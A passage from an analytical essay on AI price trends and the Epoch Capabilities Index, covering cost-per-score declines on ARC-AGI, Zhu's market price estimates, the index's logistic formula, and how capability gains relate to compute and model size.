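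Even that rate is too slow to explain the results on ARC-AGI-1. At thirteenfold a year, a price of $1 billion would take more than eight years to fall to 52 cents, but Gemini 3.1 Pro reached that price 14 months after the o3 preview. The price of a fixed score of about 75% also fell several times faster than thirteenfold a year. Either the newer models had become unusually good at this kind of puzzle, or extending o3's curve was not a reasonable way to estimate the price of 98%.

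Zhu's own estimate is much lower. He combined 21,024 posted prices with a capability scale based on benchmark scores, and calculated how the price of a model of constant capability changed from January 2025 to July 2026. The price per token fell by about 40% a year, or 1.7-fold, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%.

The fall came almost entirely from new models. Zhu found that individual models' prices fell only 7% a year, because companies tend to release a better model at a similar price instead of cutting the price of an old one, as happened with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Half of the total fall happened in two months of 2025, and there was no measurable decline from January to July 2026.

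Zhu tracks prices across the whole market, while most of the other estimates follow the cheapest model that reaches a given level. But even when he tracked the cheapest models above two fixed levels of capability, their prices fell by only 37% and 57% a year. A more important difference may be that a price per token does not reflect how many tokens a task takes. In the FrontierMath example, the price per token almost tripled while the cost of the same score fell by two-thirds.

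Buyers care most about the price of a completed task, but the evidence on how that price has changed is now less certain. In August 2026, Zhu concluded that it had stopped falling because reasoning models used more tokens per task. He withdrew the result in November. His token counts came from a single measurement in the summer of 2026, which he had applied to every earlier month. The corrected estimates are compatible with either a rise or a fall in price. He also could not test Emberson and Roodman's thirteenfold figure, because his data cover only 14 of the 87 models they found to be the cheapest at some level of performance.

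### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Prices at fixed performance show how quickly existing abilities get cheaper. To track how quickly the best models improve, researchers need a scale that keeps working after individual benchmarks become too easy. The Epoch Capabilities Index is the closest thing general models have to a chess rating. It uses a method from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

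$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)}}$$

Here $C_m$ is the model's index value, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and $\alpha_b$ is its slope, which determines how quickly scores rise with capability. Epoch estimates all three together from the scores of many models on many benchmarks. It then fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

Like METR's curve, this is a form of Elo's formula, with benchmarks as the opponents. Epoch AI notes that the index, like Elo ratings, has no highest possible value. A 400-point gain in Elo multiplies the odds against every opponent by ten, but on the index the gain needed for a tenfold increase in odds is $\ln 10/\alpha_b$ points, where $\alpha_b$ is the benchmark's slope. This is 11 points for ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21, and 29 for WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning problems with a slope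 of 0.08.

Epoch AI finds that the best index value has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. In an earlier analysis, it found about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards. From GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, the pace was about 16 points a year. At 14 points a year, a tenfold gain in odds takes a little over nine months on ARC-AGI and about two years on WeirdML.

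These gains don't show that models are adding nines of reliability. Epoch treats any score above 99.9% as 99.9%, and includes a model only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90%. The index therefore depends mostly on tests where models still make mistakes fairly often. Epoch also gave real tasks from its own work to six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the highest index values in November 2026. None of the six met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

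Most of Gemini 3.1 Pro's gain over Gemini 3 Pro on ARC-AGI-1 probably did not come from a general improvement. Its odds of success were about 16 times higher, but it scores only about 1.5 points higher on the Epoch index. At ARC-AGI's slope, that gap predicts odds 1.4 times higher, and even the largest gap consistent with the uncertainty intervals predicts odds about 3.4 times higher. Google may have trained the newer model on similar puzzles or improved some skill that is particularly useful for these puzzles.

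### Why the index gives no price in compute

The index rises in a nearly straight line, like the ratings in Hex and Connect Four, but its horizontal axis is time, and Epoch fits the index without any data on compute. The companies' spending on compute was growing quickly over the same period. Epoch estimates that it grows fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI.

Spending alone doesn't explain the yearly gain of 14 points, so dividing it by the two doublings in a fourfold increase doesn't show how many points each doubling buys. Better algorithms, better training data and longer reasoning also contributed. Companies also use some of their compute to serve customers, and a dollar buys more computation as chips improve. The yearly gain rose from 6 to 14 points with reasoning models, which shows how much a change of method can matter.

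Comparisons are cleaner within a family of models that one company trained in the same way. Meta trained several sizes of Llama 2 on the same amount of text and released them on the same day. The 70-billion-parameter model used about ten times as much training compute as the 7-billion-parameter model and scores 15 points higher. In the later Llama 3.1 family, the largest model is about 50 times the size of the smallest and scores 14 points higher, or about 8 points for each tenfold increase in size. Index values for the smaller models are uncertain by several points, and neither family is recent.

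If these rates held for today's leading models, gaining 14 points a year would require 8 to 60 times as much training compute each year. Spending has grown much more slowly, so new methods and cheaper chips probably produced a large part of the gains. For example, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model has a higher index value than the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model from nine months earlier. The smaller model is also much cheaper to run, though Meta trained it on far more text.

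The size of an index point is uncertain. Epoch says a 10-point gain should, in theory, be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. Zhu tested a similar assumption on his own scale, which ranks models much as Epoch's does. His ten most important benchmarks linked older models to newer ones, and six showed signs that newer models might have seen the questions in training.

Removing those six left the ranking almost unchanged, with a correlation of 0.998. But it changed the distances between models, which roughly halved the price difference associated with a given gain in capability under two of his three methods of handling measurement error. Zhu concludes that agreement on rankings does not justify claims about the size of gains. Epoch uses different benchmarks and a different method, so the result does not show that its line is wrong, but it does mean that a steady 14 points a year could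 look like faster or slower progress with another reasonable choice of benchmarks.
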